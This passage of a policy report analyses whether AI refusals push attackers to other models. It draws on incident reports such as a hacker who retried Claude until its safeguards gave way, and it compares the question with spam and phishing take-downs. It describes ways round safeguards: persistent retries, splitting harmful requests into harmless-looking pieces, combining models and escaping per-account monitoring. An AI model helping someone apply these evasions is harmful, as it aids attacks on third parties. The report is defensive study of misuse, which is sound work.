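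An attacker can spread requests only across models that are good enough to answer them. If only one company's model can do the hard steps, all the requests for those steps have to go to that company, which then has a better chance of noticing them. The company loses this advantage as competitors' models become able to do the same steps.

### Evidence from outside the requests

The limits on the ideal defender apply only to defences that work from the provider's ordinary records. The paper suggests getting past them by obtaining independent evidence of who is pooling the answers, making new accounts and retries costly, or restricting what users can do with the answers.

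Reliable identity checks would let a provider treat one person's accounts as one group. Brown and colleagues point out that banks already have to verify their customers, and that model providers might build on those checks. The burden falls mostly on honest users. A company that checks everybody holds a record of who asked what, which thieves or governments may want, and people without accepted documents lose access. Privacy-preserving credentials, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing their identity, might reduce the privacy risk, but Brown and colleagues did not test them. Checking only suspicious accounts, as Anthropic has begun to do against copying, spares most users, but the provider must first notice something suspicious.

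Charging for each new account deters some attackers more than others. In the test on unfamiliar tasks, an attack on an undefended service took an average of 3.45 requests, each from a fresh account. If each verified account cost a hypothetical $20, one task would cost the attacker $69. A fraudster who needs 1,000 such tasks would pay $69,000 and might give up. A group planning a single serious attack would barely notice the expense. The same $20 could also keep out a student or a user in a poor country.

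A provider can control how people use its answers without knowing who they are. It can run sensitive code for the user in a closed environment instead of handing it over, or allow an approved customer to use an ability only for an agreed purpose. Honest customers then have to work inside the provider's system and explain what they are doing, which many companies would dislike. These controls suit software but do much less for written knowledge, because a user can copy an explanation as soon as he has read it.

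## What attackers have been seen to do

Experiments show that an attacker can get around a guarded model by using other models or extra accounts. Incident reports are the main evidence of whether real attackers do this. Some come from model providers that searched their own records, and others from security companies that came across an attacker's files.

Several reports describe people who used more than one model, but that alone doesn't mean safeguards pushed anyone from one model to another. A propagandist may write with one model and make pictures with another simply because each does its job well. The cases fall into three categories. In substitution, the attacker replaces a model that will not or cannot help. In composition, each model does part of one task. In parallel use, one actor uses several models, and nothing suggests that the models were used for the same task or that one replaced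 another.

### Two commercial services in one campaign

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign in which a Russian-speaking hacker or small group broke into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The intruders relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and Amazon saw no sign that they exploited flaws in the devices. In several organisations, they then copied the full database of login credentials. They also targeted backup systems, which can be a step towards ransomware.

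The campaign used models from at least two commercial providers, which Amazon does not name. One model wrote tools, planned attacks and helped with daily work. The other supplied extra plans when the intruders needed help moving further into a network they had already entered, and they seem to have used it for a second opinion. Jones and colleagues tested a different kind of composition, in which a weak model did the parts of a task that a strong one refused. Amazon reports no refusal by either service.

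The clear displacement in this case was between targets, as the intruders left well-defended networks for easier ones. Their notes record repeated failures, and AWS rates their skill as low to medium. They got technically accurate plans from the models but struggled when a network didn't match the plan.

### A hacker who kept working on the model that refused

The strongest candidate for an attacker switching AI products because of refusals comes from Mexico. Claims Journal (2026) reports research by the Israeli company Gambit Security, which found that a hacker used Claude against Mexican government agencies from December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* identifies the products used as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,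 which ran about 75% of the remote commands. Two alleged victims dispute the findings. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems.

Claude refused some of the early requests, but the hacker kept trying with Claude until he got past the safeguards, as Anthropic confirmed. Claude still refused occasionally after the campaign had begun. Gambit says that he turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or when he needed more information. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, says in its notice *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* that he switched when Claude stopped responding to certain requests. But ThaiCERT was summarising other people's findings, so its stronger wording isn't independent evidence.

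Accounts also differ on what ChatGPT contributed. Gambit said it advised the attacker on how to proceed inside the networks. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused them. Both could be true if ChatGPT answered the requests that looked harmless and refused the rest. The public accounts don't establish whether ChatGPT did what Claude had just declined to do, so they don't show that refusals caused the attacker to switch models. Most of the work ran on Claude, even though it had refused at first.

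### One model for words, another for pictures

Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, offer more examples of composition. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian operation it calls Stop News, whose operators returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed the operation in 2024. They used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos, and sometimes to turn the scripts into prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator, though OpenAI could not confirm which one. The most popular of the resulting TikTok videos got 63,300 views, and OpenAI found no sign that the videos on the operation's YouTube channel spread further.

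VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. The operators may have switched to other kinds of content because the images had exposed them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a similar case. A user who was producing articles for African audiences that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. The user also had ChatGPT alter a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. Several of the articles appeared on African news sites, which was more than most of these operations achieved. In both cases the users divided the work according to what each product is good at, and neither case shows that a refusal led them to do so.

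Two other cases in the 2025 report look more like parallel use. A Chinese-language group that OpenAI banned for work on malware and phishing had also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of this work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead. OpenAI also linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name A2Z.

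OpenAI gives no evidence that its ban drove the A2Z actor to Anthropic, though the order of events fits that explanation. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble.ai sells deepfake-detection tools, read the report that way, telling IT Brew (2025) that bad actors were "hopping between models when they get banned". But the actor may have been using both companies' models all along, and Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* took the same link as a sign that the actor was using both.

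### After a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and found posts online that matched the report.

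The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. It is much less clear whether another model replaced ChatGPT, because OpenAI identified none. The user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines, but OpenAI could not verify this, and the claim wasn't specific to this campaign. Some cartoons posted under the campaign's hashtag were labeled as AI-generated but did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so another image generator probably made them.

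The planning may not have needed a model. The user's original request set out six lines of attack, and the status report covered five of them. The user also claimed that 300 people in the province worked on such operations, so a colleague may have done the planning instead of ChatGPT. The campaign had little effect, and its YouTube videos got single-digit views. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably hindered it more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

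Other people kept using the same model after it refused them. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, when the model refused his direct requests, asked instead for ordinary-looking pieces of code, which he probably assembled elsewhere. Researchers had tested this kind of decomposition in the laboratory, and in this case a refusal does seem to have prompted it. He worked on the same code across several conversations from a small number of accounts, a pattern that a stateful defence could track. OpenAI found no evidence that the pieces gave him anything he couldn't have got from public sources.

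OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group, likely based in China, that asked ChatGPT for insults against the dissident Li Ying. The model refused, and OpenAI does not report that the group then turned to another model. OpenAI does not offer its service in China, so the group had used software that hid its location to reach ChatGPT, even though capable Chinese open-weight models were available. OpenAI said it could not determine why the operators had chosen American models.

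The table sorts the cases that involved, or may have involved, more than one model.

| Case | Who observed it | Models | Kind of use | Did a refusal or ban cause a switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate break-ins | AWS | Two unnamed commercial services | Composition | No refusal reported |
| Mexican agencies | Gambit Security | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Composition, perhaps with some substitution | Possibly |
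| Stop News | OpenAI | ChatGPT and an unidentified video generator | Composition | Not shown; the operators returned to ChatGPT after a ban |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | OpenAI | ChatGPT and Gemini | Composition | Not shown |
| Chinese-language phishing group | OpenAI | ChatGPT, with DeepSeek under consideration | Parallel use at most | Not shown |
| A2Z | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies' models | Parallel or successive use | Possibly |
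| Campaign against Takaichi | OpenAI | ChatGPT, then no identified model | Possible substitution | Possibly |

None of the seven cases shows that a refusal or ban made an attacker change models, though three are consistent with that. The best evidence of such a switch is Anthropic's allegation that Z.ai left Claude Fable for models with weaker safeguards, but Z.ai was collecting training data, not carrying out an attack.

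### What incident reports cannot measure

Each provider sees only part of what an attacker does, so this count doesn't show that displacement is rare. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that when actors use several models, his team gets "just a glimpse" of what they are doing, Axios reports.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets. It acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the security blog mbgsec (2025), that it could see only Claude usage. In a later study of 832 accounts, Anthropic gave each actor a risk score based partly on how much the model had contributed to the harm. It calculated the score from activity on its own services and threat intelligence from elsewhere, so an attacker who did the worst part of a project on another model could receive too low a score. The law firm Mishcon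 de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched.

Attackers who get caught are often careless. Amazon could study the FortiGate campaign in detail because the intruders had left their plans and stolen credentials unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Gambit's researchers also worked from material the Mexican hacker had left exposed, including long conversations with Claude. According to Check Point (2026), they learned what had happened only after recovering files from servers he controlled. An attacker who kept his files private might have gone unnoticed in either case.

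These two investigations are still useful because an attacker's own files may contain traces of any model the attacker used, including one run locally. Both found that the attackers had used commercial services, which suggests that some attackers prefer a convenient guarded model to an unguarded one they would have to run themselves. Both attackers were careless, however, so their choices are weak evidence of what careful attackers do.

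Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have their own interests. Gambit released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Model providers' reports advertise their ability to catch misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. All but one of the cases involved models other than Claude Fable and the Mythos class. Fable's stronger safeguards may have driven misusers to other Claude models, but there may also have been less misuse of Fable and the Mythos class to find, because they were newer and had fewer users.

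It is hard for a provider to see what a user does after a successful refusal. Whether the user gives up or moves to a model on his own computer, the provider's records show a refused request and no further requests. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead only because the user came back to have a report edited. Otherwise, the refusal would have appeared to have worked.

Published cases can be a poor guide to how often refused attackers switch models, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 attackers. Of these, 300 keep trying with the same provider, 100 move to another company's model, and 600 switch to a model on their own machines. Investigators later document 10% of those who stayed, 2% of those who changed company, and none of those working locally. The public record then contains 32 cases, of which two (about 6%) involve a change of model,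 although 70% of the refused attackers changed models.

Suppose instead that the 600 gave up. The public record would still show two switches in 32 cases, but the true share would be only 10%. The provider's refusals would have stopped more than half of the attackers for good, whereas in the first version they stopped nobody for good. Telling the two apart would require observing the places attackers move to as well as the service they leave.

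## The comparison with spam that moves to undefended networks

Providers lose track of most attackers they refuse, but spammers' behaviour is much better documented. When one network improves its defences, spammers can turn to another. If people who misuse AI models do the same, one developer's refusals only send them to its competitors.

Spammers can move in two ways, however. They can switch from well-filtered inboxes to poorly filtered ones, or they can change the machines and companies they send through. A developer that refuses a misuser cuts off one of the misuser's suppliers, so the most relevant evidence comes from cases in which spammers lost the machines or companies they sent through.

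### When spammers lost their host

In 2008 spammers relied heavily on botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Criminals controlled the infected machines through central servers, and several major botnets kept theirs at McColo, a Californian hosting company that left such customers online despite complaints. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) describes how the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008 because of a Washington Post investigation.

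Spam fell immediately. Google (2009), which filtered email for businesses, measured a 70% drop. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources, saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from networks that counted spam only after blocklists had blocked much of it.

The spam came back within months. Google's next quarterly report, *Spam data and trends* (2009), put the volume back at its old level by the second half of March. If spam recovered steadily over about four months, the disconnection prevented roughly

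½ × 70% × 4 months = 1.4 months

of ordinary spam. That is a large benefit from one decision by two companies, but a temporary one.

Spam did not recover equally everywhere. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, measured the email arriving at several organisations. Spam had almost returned to its old level by April 2009 at a Japanese research network, but it stayed at about half its peak for more than four months at a company in Tokyo. Mori and colleagues could recognise messages from Srizbi, the largest botnet, by technical traces of its software, and they suspected that spammers had moved to other botnets.

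The Tokyo company's figures support only part of that explanation. From April to July 2008, it received an average of 8.8 million spam messages a month from Srizbi and 13.2 million from other sources. In March 2009 it received 0.2 million from Srizbi and 13.3 million from other sources. Spam from the other sources had grown by 29% since January, but only back to its mid-2008 level, so by then nobody had replaced the spam Srizbi used to send to this company.

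Clayton's own data, from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, also show the drop, but the provider's simpler filters became less useful. On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day for that reason. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the spam that remained. A model developer could face the same problem if its safeguards drive away the clumsiest misusers, because those who stay would be harder to catch.

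Later disconnections had less effect. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in under a month after the hosting company 3FN was disconnected, and in two days after another, Real Host, was. Security teams then attacked the botnets directly, but spam held fairly steady because spammers who lost one could "buy, rent, or deploy another". Google suspected that after McColo, spammers had built sturdier botnets that sent less spam and attracted less attention. Google sold spam filters, so it had a reason to stress how resilient spammers were, but the shrinking recovery times are hard to explain without that resilience.

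Cutting off a supplier therefore helped only until spammers replaced it, and they got faster at this with practice. Refusal also only delays misusers, who may get faster at finding substitutes.

### Phishing sites that one company knew about

Phishing sites imitate banks and other trusted organisations to steal people's login details. Banks hire specialist companies to take these sites down. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, collected 33,710 reports of suspected sites over eight weeks in early 2007 and checked each site repeatedly until it disappeared or changed. Ordinary phishing sites lasted 61.7 hours on average, although half were gone within 19.5 hours. The take-down companies believed they removed sites within a few hours.

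Both could be right, because the companies did not share their lists. Company A might know about a site imitating a bank that had hired company B. A had no reason to act and B didn't know about the site, so it stayed up. Moore and Clayton received lists from both companies, so they could measure the effect. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton's summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned of them late. Clayton estimates, using a model he calls "rough and ready", that this put an extra $326 million a year at risk, counting only two companies' lists.

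AI companies are in a similar position when they close a misuser's account, since a competitor may be serving the same person without knowing it. But sharing information about misusers is harder than sharing reports of phishing sites, which anyone can check because the sites are public. Users' requests are private and many look harmless, so a company that shared its suspicions could get an honest customer banned by other companies too.

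Sharing may also weaken the incentive to look for abuse. Eric Olson, a vice president of the security company Cyveillance, replied to Clayton that forcing strong companies to give their data to weaker competitors would drive the strong ones out of the business. He was defending his own company's interests, but finding sites does cost money. Moore and Clayton pointed to makers of antivirus software, who had shared samples of malicious code since the early 1990s and were still competing, but Olson did not accept the parallel.

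Defenders seem to remove most phishing sites faster now than in 2007, but a minority still appear to survive for days. *7 Days Later* (2025) reports that phishing sites have a median life of 5.46 hours and a mean of 54 hours. The comparison with 2007 is rough because the data sets differ.

### Crime that moves and crime that doesn't

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in the physical world. They also study the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which protecting one target reduces crime against others. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the largest review in this area. It started from more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, and found 102 that had looked for either effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations,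 and diffusion in 27%.

Those percentages describe how often each effect appeared, not how large it was. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends treating the figures as a general guide. The Center, which collects research for police forces, adds that when displacement occurs, it is usually smaller than the crime reduction.

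This is good evidence against assuming that all abuse moves, but it probably understates the risk for AI models. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find and learn another, while a person can switch models in minutes and reuse the same request.

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute diffusion partly to uncertainty. Offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, so they also avoid unprotected targets. The best-known example comes from *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, in which Ayres and Levitt (1998) examined Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows whether a car has one, so a thief has to assume that any car in the area might.

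NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack was introduced. Other causes may have contributed, but rates of other crimes barely changed, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation and suggests that few thieves moved to other kinds of crime. In high-crime areas, each additional device brought society benefits worth about fifteen times its cost. The buyers received less than a tenth of those benefits.

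Ayres and Levitt contrast the hidden transmitter with visible precautions, such as barbed wire and deadbolts, which may push crime towards people who lack them. A refusal is a visible precaution, because the misuser learns at once that this model won't help and can try another. Account monitoring works more like the hidden transmitter, because he can't tell which requests a provider will review or report. If he doesn't know which companies monitor carefully, he may be wary of all of them, including the careless ones. But he knows that nobody is monitoring a model on his own computer, so hidden monitoring can also push careful attackers towards open-weight models.

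### Who benefits when the abuser leaves

A mail filter protects the people who use it. If a network blocks 95% of the spam addressed to its customers, they receive 95% less spam, even if every blocked spammer starts writing to somebody else. For example, Spamhaus explained the low McColo figures by saying that networks behind good blocklists noticed little change because they were already blocking much of that spam. Displacement reduces the filter's benefit to the world as a whole, but its customers benefit just as much.

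A guarded model mostly protects third parties, such as the victim of a fraudulent email, who is harmed equally whichever model wrote it. If the misuser does just as well with a substitute, the refusal spares the developer some blame but does not help the victim. This is the most important difference from the spam case, and it counts against the guarded model.

Spammers and model misusers also lose different things when they move. Suppose a spammer has 100 million addresses, 40 million of them at one large network, and that network blocks him completely. He loses 40 million potential buyers, because no other network can deliver his messages to them. Now suppose a misuser would complete 60% of his projects with a guarded model and 50% with the best substitute. If the guarded model refuses him and he switches, he loses a sixth of his successes but can still attack anyone.

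A large mail network therefore has power over spammers because the people they want to reach are its customers, but a model developer has power over misusers only to the extent that its model is more capable than the alternatives. Having many customers helps the developer only by giving it more records to search for abuse.

Spammers also give up more easily than some attackers. Mori and colleagues describe greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily rejects messages from unfamiliar senders. Legitimate servers try again later, but spammers usually don't, because it isn't worthwhile for them to retry thousands of messages. A small nuisance works well against someone who makes a tiny profit on each attempt, but much less well against someone with one valuable target, like the hacker who kept questioning Claude until it helped him attack Mexican agencies. For this reason, a developer's imperfect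 safeguards probably prevent more bulk fraud than targeted intrusion, as long as trying another model is also a nuisance.

### The spammer's version of combining models

Spammers exploit well-defended companies as well as moving away from them. A spammer who takes over a genuine account at a respected mail provider writes the malicious message himself but benefits from the provider's good reputation, which makes other networks more likely to accept it. This resembles using a weak model that complies with harmful requests alongside a strong model that refuses them, because in both cases the abuser gets what he lacks from a company that would not knowingly help him.

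The comparison with spam is only partial, because a mail provider carries the whole message and can inspect it, while a guarded model's developer may receive only a harmless piece of the task. The phishing gang that Moore and Clayton call "rock-phish" is a closer match. It spread its attack across organisations that each saw only an innocent part. The companies that sold it domain names saw names that mentioned no bank, and the owners of the infected computers that relayed its traffic saw no bank pages.

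The gang's domain names had a median life of 55.1 hours, compared with 19.5 hours for ordinary phishing sites. Splitting the attack doesn't explain all of this difference, because the gang also kept replacements ready. But the defenders' response was poorly coordinated, and the correlation between removals of domain names and removals of infected machines was only 0.14. The complete site still had to be visible to victims, so anyone else who saw it could recognise it as a fake. When an attacker combines models on his own computer, defenders may have nothing comparable to see until the attack itself.

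### Whether the weakest party decides

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three ways a system's reliability can depend on the efforts of everyone involved. It can depend on the sum of their efforts ("total effort"), on the smallest effort ("weakest link") or on the largest ("best shot"). Claims that one developer's safeguards are pointless usually assume a weakest link, which applies to only some kinds of misuse.

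Suppose several models can do a task equally well, and the safeguards on model *i* stop a share *s*ᵢ of attempts. An attacker who knows this picks the least guarded model, so

share of attempts stopped = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

If three companies stop 95%, 90% and 30% of attempts, the attacker uses the third company's model and fails only 30% of the time. His failure rate would stay the same if the first company stopped 99% of attempts, but it would rise to 80% if the third company stopped 80%. If an open-weight model can do the task and refuses nothing, none of the companies can stop him by refusing.

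However, the minimum covers only models that can do the task. If the first company's model is the only one that can, the success rate depends on that company's safeguards alone, and the same improvement from 95% to 99% cuts successful attempts from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100.

Detection can follow the best-shot rule. Suppose an attacker needs three companies' services for one project, and a single report to the police or the intended victim would end it. If the companies have independent chances of 10%, 10% and 60% of noticing him, the chance that at least one does is

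1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 67.6%

The most vigilant company provides most of that protection, and the other two add only 7.6 points. But the attacker can avoid it if he doesn't need its model.

Total effort describes defenders who each hold part of the evidence. Each take-down company knew of sites that the other had missed, so their combined list was better than either company's own. Model providers would be in the same position if an attacker had split his requests among them and they compared their records.

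| Kind of misuse | Closest rule | Whose effort matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails that many models can write | Weakest link | The least guarded model that is good enough |
| A step that only one closed model can perform | None, because one party acts alone | That model's developer |
| A project split among providers that compare records | Total effort | All the providers |
| A project that ends if any one provider exposes it | Best shot | The provider with the best detection |

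A task can move from one row to another. For example, a step that only one model can perform becomes a weakest-link problem when another company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. A single project can also fall under several rules if substitutes can do most of the work but one step still requires the guarded model.

Varian also argues that when everybody shares the benefit of security and each party pays for its own effort, some parties will do too little and rely on the rest. In the weakest-link case, the company whose improvement would help most is the one that has done least, and most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers. Lojack's buyers had the same problem, since they paid the full price and received less than a tenth of the benefit. A mail network has less of this problem because the customers who pay for its filter also receive the protection.

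### Stopping abuse where the money arrives

Spammers could replace a hosting company or a botnet, but those who sold goods still had to collect payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the business that was hardest to replace. They analysed three months of spam, traced the domain names and servers behind the advertised shops, and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the payments. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software advertised in the spam.

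Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. The project's page at ICIR, an internet research centre, adds that the Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the test purchases. The figures cover spam that sells products, so they don't apply to phishing, where the criminal steals login details instead of taking a payment.

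The researchers measured who used these banks, not what would happen if the banks stopped serving spammers. A business may use a supplier because no other will have it or because that supplier is convenient, and a list of customers doesn't distinguish the two. The stronger evidence of dependence is that spammers rarely switched banks, which Virus Bulletin attributes to the cost of switching. Even so, it doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Similarly, the attackers who used leading commercial models may not have needed them.

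Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes the researchers' proposed remedy, which didn't rely on the spammers' banks. Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to a known spammer's account, much as existing restrictions block some online gambling payments. Most of the buyers' cards came from the United States, and a spammer who finds a new bank still can't change the banks that issued those cards. One drawback is that somebody must decide who counts as a known spammer, and a mistake could cut off an honest shop's income.

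This part of the comparison carries over to AI models because an attacker can change his own tools but has much less choice about the systems his victims use. A fraudster who switches models must still get his message into the victim's inbox and the money out of the victim's bank, and the mail network and the bank can each stop him without knowing which model he used. Other kinds of misuse can be stopped at other points, such as the social media accounts that the campaign against Takaichi needed.

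## Which steps safeguards still control

Unlike a bank or a mail network, a model developer can only withhold its own model's help. People disagree about how much that achieves when attackers can use other models.

### The argument that safeguards are moot

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, applies the argument to hacking and concludes that "restriction is a losing battle". He argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and that attackers can make them more useful than closed models by removing their refusals and retraining them for attack. He thinks few attackers will rely heavily on a closed model whose provider watches them and can block them. Restrictions therefore fall mainly on defenders, who have more people and computing power than attackers and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that a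 skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation, so AI probably adds more to defence than to attack.

Saxe objects to refusals and restricted access but would keep some other safeguards. He wants closed models to offer strong hacking abilities widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, discusses the defences that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Nearly all of these defences assume that misusers can't get a model's weights, so open-weight models are likely to undermine most or all of them. The February essay concludes that nobody has a plan for dangerous abilities in open-weight models, which is gloomier than Saxe's conclusion from similar facts that developers should restrict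 less.

Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored models doesn't fit the FortiGate and Mexican cases, though more careful attackers may behave as he expects. If they avoid the strongest models for fear of being caught, they have to use weaker ones, so the monitoring has still had some effect.

### The argument for guarding the hardest steps

Defenders of safeguards accept that a developer can't stop an attacker from getting help with easy work, but they argue that safeguards matter where a project needs something weaker models can't supply. Amodei writes that making a biological weapon "still takes an enormous amount of expertise", and he worries that a sufficiently capable model could remove that barrier. He concedes that all models can be jailbroken, so Anthropic adds a classifier that blocks answers related to such weapons. If expertise is the barrier, an open-weight model that can explain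 textbook biology matters little unless it can also replace the expert.

OpenAI reasons similarly about hacking. It said in August 2026 that advanced models should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do, which only requires keeping some ability from attackers for a while.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects closed models to be so far ahead that open-weight ones hardly matter. In an exchange quoted in the February essay, he suggests that governments with access to far stronger AI would probably discover a terrorist group using an open-weight model, though he says he isn't confident. The essay objects that this would take worldwide surveillance of open-model users, which no country could impose alone. Guarding the hardest steps doesn't depend on Kokotajlo being right, because the closed model needs to be ahead only on a step the attacker can't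 do without.

Saxe and OpenAI both want defenders to have the best tools, but they disagree on whether everyone else should get them at the same time. The answer depends on how useful a few months' head start is and how many defenders a restricted programme leaves out.

### Three kinds of step

Most harmful projects involve several steps, and a refusal has a different effect depending on the step.

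| Kind of step | Example from a network break-in | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute can do it | Writing a deceptive email | Sends the attacker to another model |
| Hard, but looks harmless | Understanding a large, unfamiliar program | Also blocks honest users who ask the same thing |
| Hard and recognisably harmful | Turning a newly found flaw in a well-protected system into a working attack | Leaves the attacker with weaker models and his own skill |

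Steps in the last two rows are bottleneck steps, which the attacker cannot complete with substitutes alone. A developer can fully control only those in the last row, because they are the only steps where it can both recognise the danger from the request itself and deny the attacker something he can't get elsewhere. A step leaves that row when an undefended model becomes able to complete it, or when an attacker finds a way to split it into harmless-looking parts.

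"Recognisably harmful" describes the request, not the person making it. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real and worth fixing. He compares this ability to a hammer, which builders use but which can also be a weapon. So in hacking, even the last row includes honest users, and a developer that wants to serve them has to check who they are.

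### A project of four steps

Suppose a project has four steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances of the others. The project's chance of success is then the product of the four chances. All the figures here are invented.

| What the attacker can use | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
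| Unguarded frontier model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.487 |
| Guarded model for steps 1 to 3, substitute for step 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| The same, with a better substitute at step 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.487 |
| Guarded model throughout, with step 4 partly split into harmless parts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.244 |

With an unguarded frontier model, the attacker succeeds almost half the time. If the model refuses the last step but helps with all the others, he succeeds about 8% of the time.

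That protection holds only if the substitute is bad at step 4. If an open-weight model reaches 0.6 on that step, the attacker's chance of success returns to 0.487 and the guarded model's refusal no longer reduces it, even though its safeguards work as before. If he can instead raise his chance at step 4 to 0.3 by getting part of it from the guarded model in harmless pieces, the refusal still halves his overall chance of success. Limiting the attacker to harmless answers also gave partial protection in the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, where it cut the gain by about a third.

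Refusing one step multiplies the attacker's overall chance of success by the substitute's chance at that step divided by the frontier model's chance. Refusing only step 1 multiplies it by 0.9/0.95, which lowers it from 0.487 to 0.462. Refusing only step 2 lowers it to 0.410, and refusing only step 3 lowers it to 0.271. Most developers would find it easiest to refuse a request for a deceptive email, but if that is step 1, refusing it barely lowers the attacker's chance of success.

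The guarded model also helps the attacker even while it refuses step 4, because its work on the first three steps raises his chance of success from 0.036 to 0.081. Most of the increase comes from step 3, where the substitute succeeds 50% of the time and the guarded model 90%. If step 3 looks harmless, the developer can't easily withhold this help.

The calculation allows one attempt at each step. If an attacker can try step 4 ten times with the substitute, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A weak model often makes the same mistake every time, so repetition will usually help less. Still, a bottleneck limits an attacker much more when each failure wastes weeks or alerts somebody than when a program can test the result in seconds.

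### Hacking and the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6 Astra model closely matches the argument for guarding the hardest steps. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines such a model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

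OpenAI released Astra widely two days later but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public version refuses to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and that security specialists can apply for wider access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

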